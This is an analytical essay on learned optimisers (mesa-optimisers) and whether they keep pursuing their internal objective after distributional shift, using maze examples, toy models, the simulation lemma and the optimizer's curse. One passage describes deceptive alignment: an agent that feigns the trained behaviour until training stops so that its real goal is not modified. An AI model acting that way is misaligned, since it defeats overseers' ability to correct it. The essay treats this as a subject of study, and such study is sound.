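# Distributional shift and why a learned optimiser should keep pursuing its internal objective

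## Learned optimisers, internal objectives and distributional shift

In machine learning, a *learned optimiser* is a trained system that itself searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Researchers also call it a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced that name and examines, in theory, what happens when training produces such a system and nobody has directly chosen its objective.

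A learned optimiser's internal objective may differ from the one its designers trained it for, and the difference may go unnoticed until the system meets a situation that was not in its training. Whether the system then keeps pursuing its own objective or stops working depends on how it computes its behaviour.

### What training selects

Developers train a neural network rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. They choose a score, called the *training objective* (the base objective in the 2019 paper), and a learning algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters to improve that score on the training data. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which makes a very long series of small local improvements. For an image classifier, the training objective might be the share of correct labels. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives numerical rewards, it is generally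 the expected total reward.

A network's training score depends almost entirely on its outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training data get the same score, whatever goes on inside them, so training leaves open what sort of procedure the network ends up running.

One possibility is a *heuristic policy*, a fixed mapping from situations to actions that is tuned in training and compares no alternatives when it acts. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by looking ahead. Heuristics also turn up where one might expect a general algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined how language models answer arithmetic prompts and found a "bag of heuristics", neurons that each respond to some pattern in the prompt and slightly boost the correct answer. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200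 top neurons for each arithmetic operator to such a heuristic. For most heuristics, switching off the matching neurons hurt performance more on the prompts the heuristic covers than on other prompts.

A learned optimiser has a *world model*, which predicts what an action will lead to, and an *evaluator*, which estimates how good the predicted situation is. It runs candidate actions or plans through both and acts on the one the evaluator rates highest. Its *internal objective* (or mesa-objective) is the criterion it uses to rank them.

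Why would training ever produce the more elaborate thing? One reason is that search can be the shorter program. Writing down the route through one long maze takes an instruction for every turn, while a general path-finding procedure is brief, so a training process that favours simple solutions might find a solver for all mazes even if it only ever saw one. The other reason is variety, and here Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, and the environment contains $N$ different situations, each needing a completely different policy. Building a system that can do $x$ bits of search while it runs costs $f(x)$ bits of training. Training has to spread what remains over all $N$ situations, whereas the system can spend its own search entirely on the situation in front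 of it. Each situation therefore gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits of optimisation. One more bit of run-time search is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than $N$ bits. When $N$ is small, tuned heuristics are the better buy; when $N$ is huge, search wins. The paper admits that the simplifications are questionable. The shakiest is probably the assumption that every situation needs its own policy from scratch, since real situations have a lot in common and heuristics live off exactly that.

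Other pressures favour heuristics over search. A stored rule is faster than a search, so any limit on computing time favours the rule. Gradient descent may also never reach a search procedure if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

How often training produces a learned optimiser is therefore an empirical question. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that he had "no idea", but guessed that most systems at the time were not learned optimisers. There is now at least one good candidate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, uses search to plan. In a later essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger expected coherent goal-pursuing agents to come mainly from heavy training on tasks that involve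 influencing the world over long periods, and thought that developers had so far done little such training.

### Three objectives that can come apart

It is easy to read a goal into something that has none. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and it does this very reliably, but it runs no search of any kind. A human designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water, and the cap is what came out. A planning program, by contrast, generates candidate plans, predicts their results and keeps the ones that do well by some criterion. In the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues, the cap has a purpose and the planner has a goal. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense. Whether it also has a goal is a fact about the algorithm it runs, and good results alone do not settle it. (The paper concedes that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimiser", which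 makes the internal check hard as well.)

An observer can infer a system's *behavioural objective*, which is the objective its behaviour appears to serve, whatever happens inside. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from the behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Interpreted loosely enough, everything has a behavioural objective, but it may be uninformative, as with a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. A more interesting case is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it had no very coherent internal objective and consisted largely of heuristics, yet anyone watching would say that it was trying to win.

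A cleaning robot can illustrate the difference between the training objective, the internal objective and the objective an observer would infer from behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose internal objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. Its world model wrongly predicts that vacuuming destroys dirt, so it cleans and scores well in training. To extend their example, suppose that the training objective rewards a clean room with the owner's belongings intact, that the training rooms had only dirt on the floor, and that the robot makes the same mistake about anything it can vacuum. In a house where a child has left a jigsaw on the carpet, the robot would vacuum up the jigsaw. This fails the training objective, but the robot is still pursuing its internal objective of reducing the amount of stuff in existence. An observer who saw it vacuum up both the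 dust and the jigsaw would infer that its objective was to get small objects into its dust bag.

If the mistake in its world model is corrected, the robot no longer has a reason to clean, because moving dirt from the floor to a bag doesn't reduce the amount of dirt in existence. Its internal objective hasn't changed. On AXRP, Hubinger said one would hope that the behavioural and internal objectives basically coincide wherever a system has a meaningful internal objective, but the robot example shows that this requires an accurate world model.

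The relation between the training objective and the internal one is looser still. For an idealised learned optimiser, with parameters $\theta$ and policy $\pi_\theta$, the 2019 paper writes it roughly like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{training}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{internal}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training picks the parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on the training objective, while the system picks that policy by its internal objective. The training objective influences the internal objective only through the system's behaviour on the training data.

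### Kinds of distributional shift

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it encounters later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, describes a model that learns from one probability distribution over situations, $p_0$, and then operates under another, $p^*$. It warns that such a system may perform badly while wrongly rating its performance as good.

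Some shift is unavoidable, if only because the date keeps advancing, as Hubinger pointed out on AXRP. Continuing to train the system after release doesn't help much, because it still meets each new situation with only what it learned before, and is corrected only after it has acted. Most shifts are harmless, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that no general rule links the distance between two distributions to the risk of catastrophe. A small change in something relevant can be more serious than a large change in something irrelevant, which has no effect.

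Surveys often sort distributional shifts by cause. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), for example, uses selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. For systems that act, it is more useful to ask which part of the interaction has changed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by describing each environment with a "context" that determines where the system starts, what it observes, what its actions do and what earns reward. The system trains on some contexts and then encounters others.

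*Unfamiliar inputs* sound like the mildest change. The world works as before but looks different, as when a self-driving car that learned in dry daylight meets fog at night. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls this "unseen data shift", where an attribute, such as colour, takes values that never appeared in the training data. Language model agents, which carry out tasks by calling external tools, can also meet unfamiliar inputs. In one test in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the tools' meaningful names with random identifiers, so the agents had to work out from the documentation what each tool did.

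*Changed consequences of actions* can be harder to spot because everything may look normal. For example, the car turns the wheel as it did in training, but the road is icy. Lv and colleagues gave agents a tool that multiplied a number by 0.5 in training and by 0.1 in the test. They kept the interface the same and updated the description that the agent could read. Agents trained by reinforcement learning followed the new rule better than agents trained to imitate example runs, which tended to fall back on the old number.

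Distributional shift can also produce *broken correlations*, where features that occurred together in training no longer do. Suppose that every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A classifier can label all the training examples correctly by learning either shape or colour, so its training accuracy doesn't show which it learned. Objectives can be ambiguous in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. Later it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to a blue door, which is what the training objective rewards. If it wanders about uselessly, it lacks *capability robustness*, because its competence did not carry over to the new maze. If it navigates skilfully to a red object, it has capability robustness but lacks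 *alignment robustness*, because what it pursues no longer agrees with the training objective. This last outcome is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. If the agent is a learned optimiser whose internal objective was redness all along, it was *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its objective agreed with the training objective on the training data but not in all later situations.

The remaining kind is *new options becoming available*. Kirk and colleagues assume a fixed set of possible actions, so this kind falls outside their scheme, but *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests it directly. The agent trains with one set of actions and then has to use a new set, helped by observations, such as a video, of what each new action does. Lv and colleagues did something similar by adding a tool that did in one call what had previously taken several. New options matter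 especially for learned optimisers. Another imaginary robot in the 2019 paper has the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner as its internal objective. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so it cleans floors. Then it comes across a potted plant and finds that the soil is a much better source, though its objective and skill haven't changed.

Real deployments mix these kinds of shift, and problems can accumulate in systems that act over many steps. Lv and colleagues call shifts "cascading" when one odd observation enters the agent's history and influences every later decision.

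### The claim of 2019

In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that after a distributional shift a learned optimiser should pursue its internal objective more robustly than the training objective, "since its behavior is directly computed according to it". The system uses its internal objective in every choice it makes, including after training, when the training objective that shaped it no longer plays a part.

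Strictly, that sentence of the paper compares two objectives. The comparison with heuristic policies comes from the paper's discussion of generalisation, where the idea is that a system that searches can work out a new action as soon as it meets a new situation, whereas tuned heuristics need more training to change. Hubinger combined the two points on AXRP, saying that a searching model and a set of heuristics may be indistinguishable in training and still generalise very differently.

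All of this was an expectation, not a theorem. The paper says "we should expect", supports the claim with a single clause, and in its conclusion describes the whole work as "still only speculative". A footnote adds that the authors assume search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The claim applies whatever the internal objective is, including when it matches the training objective and the designers hoped it would persist. Whether or not the objectives match, the claim relies on premises about the search and the world model that a shift might itself make false.

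## The argument that computed behaviour survives a shift

Written out in full, the argument behind the 2019 claim has four premises:

1. A learned optimiser picks its actions by predicting what each would lead to and scoring the predictions on its internal objective.
2. Once training ends, its outputs no longer depend on the training objective.
3. Training selected a heuristic policy only for how it did in the training situations, and nothing re-selects it when it meets a new one.
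4. The shift leaves the learned optimiser's objective, world model and search in working order.

Given all four, a learned optimiser in a new situation works out which action serves its internal objective, whereas a heuristic policy does whatever its old rules produce.

### How much each premise carries

A learned optimiser, by definition, scores predicted outcomes on an internal objective. By the same definition, that objective is whatever the search actually selects for, regardless of how the code labels it. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, described a badly written maze program. A variable called "my_utility" favours the longest path, but the function called "my_maximizer" actually minimises, so the program finds the shortest one. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one the programmer wrote down.

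However, search may not produce all of a system's behaviour. Filan remarked that he spends a lot of his time almost on autopilot. Hubinger agreed that a massive search before every muscle movement would be intractable, and suggested that people might run on heuristics and use careful planning to revise them. Some game-playing programs also combine search with heuristics. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program whose tree search starts from learned guesses about good moves and positions. In a mixed system, the argument covers only the behaviour that the search selects, and the rest is as vulnerable to a shift as any other heuristic.

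The premise about the end of training is close to a fact about software. Once training ends, nobody adjusts the system by its score, so the score can no longer change its behaviour. But this is equally true of a heuristic policy, which is also connected to the training objective only through what training left in its parameters. The premise therefore helps to explain why a system might diverge from the training objective, but gives no reason to think that a searcher's behaviour survives a shift better than a heuristic's.

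The training objective can still influence a learned optimiser's choices, but only if the optimiser knows about it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. The training objective rewards reaching corner A, while the agent's internal objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. The agent knows that training can modify it only after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B in a training episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. So it goes to A and looks perfectly trained until the modifications stop. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. The agent follows the same internal objective throughout, even though its behaviour changes abruptly after the second episode.

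The premise about heuristics depends on when the optimising happens. The Conjecture essay distinguishes *direct* optimisation, which computes a solution when a problem arises, from *amortised* optimisation, which learns a mapping from problems to solutions. Learning the mapping takes far more computation than using it, but that computation is spread over many uses. An amortised system handles an unfamiliar problem by applying the mapping it has already learned instead of computing a new solution, so its success depends entirely on how far that mapping generalises.

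This dependence need not cause failure. Learned mappings often work some way beyond their training data, and a fixed rule can keep working if the change doesn't affect anything it relies on. A harder problem for the argument is that its premise also applies to the learned optimiser. Training selected the optimiser's world model, evaluator and search procedure for how they performed in the training situations, and nothing re-selects them after a shift either.

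So the argument depends most on the premise that the parts still work after a shift, which the 2019 sentence leaves unstated. There is some reason to doubt this even for the search procedure alone. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) describes a network that learns to improve a population of candidate actions. Under distributional shift it consistently beat the other methods in the comparison. The paper reports that it generalises better than policies that generate actions directly, but that the learned procedure is still mostly tailored to its training distribution. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which learned optimisation methods failed on problems unlike those in their training, while classical algorithms stayed robust. A learned search procedure can itself be a finely tuned heuristic. A shift can also make the world model wrong or change what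 the goal refers to.

### A maze with one red door

Suppose that in the red-door maze of the 2019 paper, the training objective gives 10 points for reaching the door and subtracts 1 for each step. In training, the door is red and 4 steps away, and a 7-step detour also leads to it. A planner takes the short route and scores 10 − 4 = 6. A policy that has memorised the four moves also scores 6. The training scores therefore can't distinguish the planner from the memorised policy, or a planner that seeks doors from one that seeks red things.

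Now a visible wall blocks the short route. Both planners predict that the old moves will fail, so they take the detour and score 10 − 7 = 3. The memorised policy repeats the old moves, pushes against the wall until the episode ends after 20 steps, and scores −20.

Suppose the short route stays open instead, but someone repaints the door blue and leaves a red object at the end of a separate 7-step route. The door-seeking planner still walks to the door and scores 6. The red-seeking planner walks to the red object. It scores 3 by its own objective but −7 by the training objective, because it loses a point for each of its seven steps and never reaches the door. The memorised policy ignores colour, so it makes its four moves, reaches the blue door and scores 6.

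Scored by the training objective, the results look like this:

| Situation | Door-seeking planner | Red-seeking planner | Memorised route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wall across the short route | 3 | 3 | −20 |
| Blue door, red object elsewhere | 6 | −7 | 6 |

### Two comparisons in one claim

When people say that a learned optimiser robustly pursues its internal objective, they may be comparing two objectives or two systems.

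The comparison between objectives is about which objective a single learned optimiser's behaviour serves better after the shift. In the repainted maze, the red-seeking planner scores 3 by its own objective, the highest possible score there, but −7 by the training objective, when 6 was possible. This is the comparison in the 2019 sentence. It shows no difference when the two objectives match, as with the door-seeking planner, whose two scores are equal in every maze.

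Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an illustration. To a first approximation, evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes, but people care about things such as food and company, and few care how common their genes are. In surroundings very unlike those of their ancestors, people build computers, and some decide not to have children. They pursue their own goals capably but perform badly on evolution's objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Hubinger later warned on AXRP that the example can easily mislead, since humans are not machine learning models. It shows that a selection process can produce an optimiser that stays competent in new conditions while neglecting what it was selected for, but not how often gradient descent does so.

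The comparison between systems is about whether a searcher or a heuristic policy keeps to its objective better after a shift. The walled maze favours the argument, since the planners score 3 and the memorised route scores −20. This version depends on the premise about heuristics, and it also has a measurement problem. A heuristic policy has no internal objective, so the evaluator has to choose one to score it against. If that objective is "make these four moves", the memorised policy gets the best possible score even when a wall blocks it, because it still tries to make those moves. A fair test would use an objective that explains the behaviour in training, such as reaching the red door, and keep it fixed when the maze changes.

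On the training objective, the memorised route scores 13 points higher than the red-seeking planner when the door changes colour and 23 points lower when the wall goes up. Both results occur because the route doesn't respond to changes in the maze. A developer can't use either comparison to decide which system to prefer.

### Choosing a plan and getting the result

"Pursuing an objective" is ambiguous as well. Write $M$ for the system's world model. A learned optimiser chooses the plan

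$$a^* = \arg\max_a \ \mathbb{E}_M\big[O_{\text{internal}} \mid a\big],$$

which is the plan with the best expected score according to that model. If pursuing the internal objective only means choosing $a^*$, then a learned optimiser does it in any situation, nearly by definition. ("Nearly", because a real search examines some of the options and may miss the best one.) On this reading a distributional shift could hardly refute the claim, short of breaking the search.

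The substantive claim is that the chosen plan also does well in the world, as judged by the internal objective. This requires $\mathbb{E}_W[O_{\text{internal}} \mid a^*]$ to be high too, where $W$ is what really happens, and that does not follow from any definition.

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, drew a closely related distinction in *Selection vs Control*, an essay replying to the 2019 work. A *selection* process can try many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best. A *control* process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and cannot go back to try another. A chess program is a controller with a selector inside it, because it considers many moves before playing one. Its quality as a selector depends on how good its choices are within its world model, while its quality as a controller depends on how well it does in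 the real environment. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory. One commenter on the essay concluded that if the model doesn't match reality, a system may fail to optimise anything around it, even while it searches for good plans.

The maze shows how large the gap can be. I said the wall was in plain view, but it could instead be invisible until the agent bumps into it.

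A planner with the old map picks the short route, which is the best choice according to that map, with a predicted score of 6. Suppose it hits the wall on its third step. If it then corrects the map, it walks back two steps and takes the detour, for a total of 12 steps and a score of −2. If it never corrects the map, it keeps choosing the blocked route and ends on −20, the same score as the memorised policy.

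Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, ran a fuller version of this experiment. Each day their agent had to cross a grid from home to food, sensing only the squares next to it, and some of the barriers moved overnight. Agents that remembered what they had met, kept updating a map and used it to plan beat simpler agents that mixed random moves with steps towards the food. In large, difficult grids, the simpler agents needed over 20 times as many steps. The planners lost their advantage when the barriers moved too much or the agent's sense of its own position was too unreliable. Agents that only planned could do drastically worse, because some days required exploring. The researchers designed these planners by hand, so the result isn't evidence about what training produces, but it suggests that a searcher's advantage depends a lot on how quickly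 it updates its map.

### Mikulik's reason, and his doubts about it

In a comment on Demski's essay, Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, said his intuition was that searchers, which he called selectors, generally have "more coherently defined counterfactual behaviour", meaning that it is clearer what they would do in situations they haven't met. Even when the input is nothing like those in training, he argued, a selector goes on picking whatever its internal objective rates highly, "because that's how selectors work". A controller that serves an objective without selecting seemed to him more likely to stop working completely.

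Mikulik had "fairly low confidence" in this argument. He thought a system could plausibly behave coherently across a very broad range of situations without doing any selection. He would have liked a distinction based on behaviour alone, since behaviour causes the damage, but he and his co-authors couldn't find one. Demski agreed that a controller without internal selection seems more likely to be incoherent outside its training distribution, but he also called the argument low-confidence.

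Mikulik's argument has a further weakness. The way a selector works guarantees only that it chooses an output it scores highly, not that the output achieves the objective. For the choice to produce competent behaviour in the world, the world model must be good enough in the new situation, which the original argument also assumes.

In a later discussion, Mikulik said he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers. He still held that, however they are best described, their own goals will in general differ from the reward they were trained on. This change preserves a looser form of the comparison between objectives but removes much of the basis for the comparison between systems.

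The 2019 paper raises a similar doubt in a footnote, which leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. If search isn't necessary, some systems that don't search will also keep pursuing an objective after a shift. That would weaken the contrast between systems that search and those that don't, but not the claim about systems that search.

The argument is weaker still if search isn't sufficient. Imagine a maze planner whose evaluator scores red objects higher in bright rooms and blue ones higher in dim rooms. In every room it picks the plan it rates highest, as the definition requires. One could call the whole list of preferences its objective, but we can't predict from that list what the planner will seek in a room lit by a flickering bulb. Its behaviour there is still "directly computed" from something, but the fact that it searches isn't enough to settle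 whether that something counts as the same objective.

### Why varied training favours search

The argument applies only to systems that search, so it matters when training would produce one. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, training splits $P$ bits between tuning for $N$ situations and building a search procedure, at a cost of $f(x)$ for $x$ bits of search. The best amount of search is

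$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The paper leaves $f$ unspecified. To get numbers out, take $P = 1000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, so that each extra bit of search costs more than the last. The optimum is then $x^* = N/2$, as long as the budget allows it:

| Situations | Bits from tuning | Bits from search | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
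| 10 | 97.5 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search adds only 2.5 bits to what tuning alone would give. With 50, it raises the total by more than half. With 100, the formula gives 50 bits of search, which would take 2,500 bits of training. That is more than the total available, so all the training goes into search and none into tuning.

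These results depend on several assumptions. One is that training finds the best split, which gradient descent may not do.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. If 50 mazes fall into 10 families and one policy solves every maze in a family, the relevant $N$ is 10, and search again supplies 5 bits of 102.5. Hubinger and colleagues concede that $N$ is vague, because one could divide an environment into situations at several levels.

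Another assumption is that the cost of building a search procedure doesn't depend on $N$. The paper's defence is that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, so the cost should be *relatively* independent. I find this the least convincing part

 of the model, because efficient search usually exploits the structure of a particular kind of problem. Finding the longest path, for instance, is easy in a network whose one-way links never loop back and very hard in networks generally. Suppose that a searcher fit for more varied surroundings costs proportionally more to build, say $f(x) = Nx^2/10$. The best amount of search is then 5 bits however large $N$ gets. At $N = 50$ it supplies 5 bits of a total of 22.5. Search still makes up a larger share than it did at $N = 10$, but only because tuning has become so thin.

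Finally, the model includes no penalty for search at run time, only a limit set by the available computing power. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, add a penalty of $\alpha k$ for planning $k$ steps ahead, on top of the $k$ steps themselves. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the red-door maze, the planner scores 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 in training, against 6 for the memorised route, so training would favour the memorised route. With the wall in plain view, the planner scores 10 − 7 − 3.5 = −0.5, against −20 for the memorised route, so training would have removed the search that would have helped later. Labiosa and Hanna's remedy is an agent that acts on a fast learned policy when that policy's confidence is high and plans otherwise. It reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or always reacted.

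One can also extend the toy model past the end of training, which Hubinger and colleagues don't do. Suppose the system meets one situation that training never covered and that, by assumption, needs its own policy. Tuning for the other situations doesn't help there, so only the search is left. A system from the 10-situation environment drops from 102.5 bits to 5, one from the 50-situation environment drops from 32.5 to 25, and a purely heuristic policy drops to 0. This is the most extreme version of the comparison between systems, and it assumes that the search works as well in the new situation as in the old ones.

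Adding tuning and search together also hides a change in what the bits are for. This is harmless during training, because training selected both for their effect on the training objective. In the new situation, the 25 bits of search serve the internal objective. A door-seeking planner uses them to find the door, and a red-seeking planner uses them to find something red.

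## What has to keep working after the shift

Even if a planner's search still works in a new situation, the planner can choose badly because the search relies on predictions and scores that may now be wrong. The concepts that make up its internal objective may also fit the new situation poorly, because they were learned in training.

### How prediction errors add up along a plan

The *simulation lemma*, a result from reinforcement learning, shows how accurate a world model has to be. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on how a system should explore.

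Suppose the system earns between 0 and $R$ points per step by its internal objective, and a point earned one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much. The most it can collect is $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that it scores every situation correctly, but its model gets some transition probabilities wrong. For any situation and action, the model puts at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next situations, as measured by the *total variation* distance between the predicted and real probabilities.

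Take one fixed plan, which may include contingencies. Let $D$ be the largest gap, over all starting situations, between the total that the model predicts for the plan and the total that the plan really earns. The current step adds nothing to the gap. At the next step, the misplaced probability can shift the predicted total by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. Even where the model gets the next situation right, it can go wrong later, which adds at most another $D$. Both errors lie one step ahead, so they count $\gamma$ times as much:

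$$D \le \gamma\left(\frac{\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + D\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A planner also uses the faulty model to pick the plan. The model may underrate the plan that is really best by up to $D$, and overrate the plan it picks by up to $D$. Since the chosen plan looked at least as good as the best one, the planner loses at most

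$$2D \le \frac{2\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the best possible total is 10. An error of 1% per step gives a maximum loss of 1.8. An error of 10% gives a bound of 18, which is more than the best possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound gets this large because it counts new misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr track how much the predicted and real distributions must still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. At 10% error per step, the guaranteed overlap is 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty. This gives a tighter bound:

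| Discount $\gamma$ | Best possible total | Error per step | Maximum loss, original lemma | Maximum loss, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 18.00 | 9.47 |

Even the better bound allows a long-sighted planner with 10% errors to lose nearly everything. A planner that gives most weight to the next step or two loses at most about a fifth of what it could have had.

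No analysis can tighten Lobel and Parr's bound for a fixed plan, because they give an example that reaches it. In the example's real environment, a state that gives 1 point per step lasts forever. In the model, that state changes with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step to one that gives nothing. At 10% error and $\gamma = 0.9$, the model predicts a discounted total of 5.3 points instead of 10. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees have to come from how the model is trained.

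These points are all measured on the internal objective, so the lemma does not limit how badly the planner can do on the training objective.

Training can make a model accurate on average over the situations it covered, but the lemma requires a limit on the error for every situation and action. A shift can raise the error at a changed transition to as much as 100%. The guarantee then no longer holds, but the planner may still do well, because an error lowers its score only if it affects the plan the system picks or the plan it should have picked. Repainting the door in the maze changes no transitions. The hidden wall lowers the planner's score because it makes the model overrate the short route. A model can also miss a better plan. If someone opens a gap that puts the door two steps away, and the map doesn't include the gap, the planner takes its old route and scores 6 instead of 8.

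The planner doesn't have to know in advance which shift has happened. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe a planner that keeps a joint belief about the state of the world and which of its mechanisms have changed, and updates that belief with each observation. They prove that its value function keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. A delivery rover with such a planner could work out that the ground has become slippery and plan accordingly. It may not be able to tell exactly what changed, because different changes can produce the same observations. A more serious limit is that it can only consider changes that its model has the variables to express.

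### Why a longer search can choose worse

The simulation lemma above assumed a perfect evaluator. If the evaluator's score for each step can be off by up to $\varepsilon_R$, the original version of the lemma adds $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the maximum loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, errors of up to 0.1 per step add 2 points to that maximum. Because search selects options with high scores, it favours options that the evaluator overrates as well as options that are good.

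Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions. Their example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. The estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will on average expect 0.85 and get 0. The average overestimate grows to about 1.5 with 10 options, about 3.2 with 1,000, and about 4.9 with a million. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) finds the same effect in best-of-*n* sampling, where a language model writes several answers and a scorer picks one.

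A searcher can overrate the option it picks and still choose well. In Smith and Winkler's example every option is worth 0, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen. If the options really differ and the evaluator is equally noisy about all of them, a longer search leads to better choices, although it also makes the searcher more overoptimistic. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses language-model systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. If real differences account for a quarter of the variance in the scores, then on average a quarter of the winner's apparent lead is real. The best of 10 candidates scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average and is really about 0.4 above. The best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 above and is really about 0.8 above.

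They stop improving when the evaluator is much worse at judging some options than others, which is what one should expect after a shift. Suppose a planner has one familiar option, which the evaluator correctly scores at 2. It also considers some unfamiliar options, each really worth −1, and the evaluator scores these with errors of standard deviation 1. An unfamiliar option wins if the evaluator overrates it by more than 3. This is rare for any single option but nearly certain to happen somewhere in a large enough set:

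| Unfamiliar options considered | Chance of picking one of them | Average real value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.96 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 74% | −0.22 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 |

In this case, more computing power makes the planner do worse by its own internal objective. *Decision System Engineering* describes a related problem in auctions. If ten people bid for an item worth the same to all of them, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a planner that picks the option with the highest estimated value will rarely pick a well-understood option over nine poorly understood ones of equal value.

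Leaving the usual routine only for something that looks better offers less protection than it seems to. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that does harm of size $e$, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also $e$. The change looks like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases it appears to gain about $0.5e$ on average when it actually loses $e$.

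Search can produce a distributional shift by itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model accurately predicts the results of different treatments on historical data and passes several standard checks. The treatment it ranks highest is one for which the data are sparse. The model predicts a result about as good as the best achievable one, but the real result is zero. The optimiser has moved to a region where its model is poor, even though the outside world hasn't changed. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables behaves similarly.

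Smith and Winkler recommend the standard remedy, which is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and pull it towards the value expected beforehand. If a planner had an accurate estimate of how unreliable its scores for the unfamiliar options were, it would stick with the familiar one. But training gives little evidence about how unreliable its evaluator is in a new situation. Strong Go programs can still lose badly in certain unfamiliar positions, even though they search thousands of positions per move.

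A heuristic policy doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't compare options when it acts. It may do something useless after a shift, but it won't search for the option that an evaluator scores least accurately. This is an advantage over a searcher with a poor evaluator, and the 2019 argument omits it.

### What robust competence requires

The simulation lemma shows that planning with an accurate model produces good plans. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved something close to the converse in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*: an agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

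Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it responds to cold by making the room colder. To keep the room warm through any such rewiring, a device would need information about what each mechanism does.

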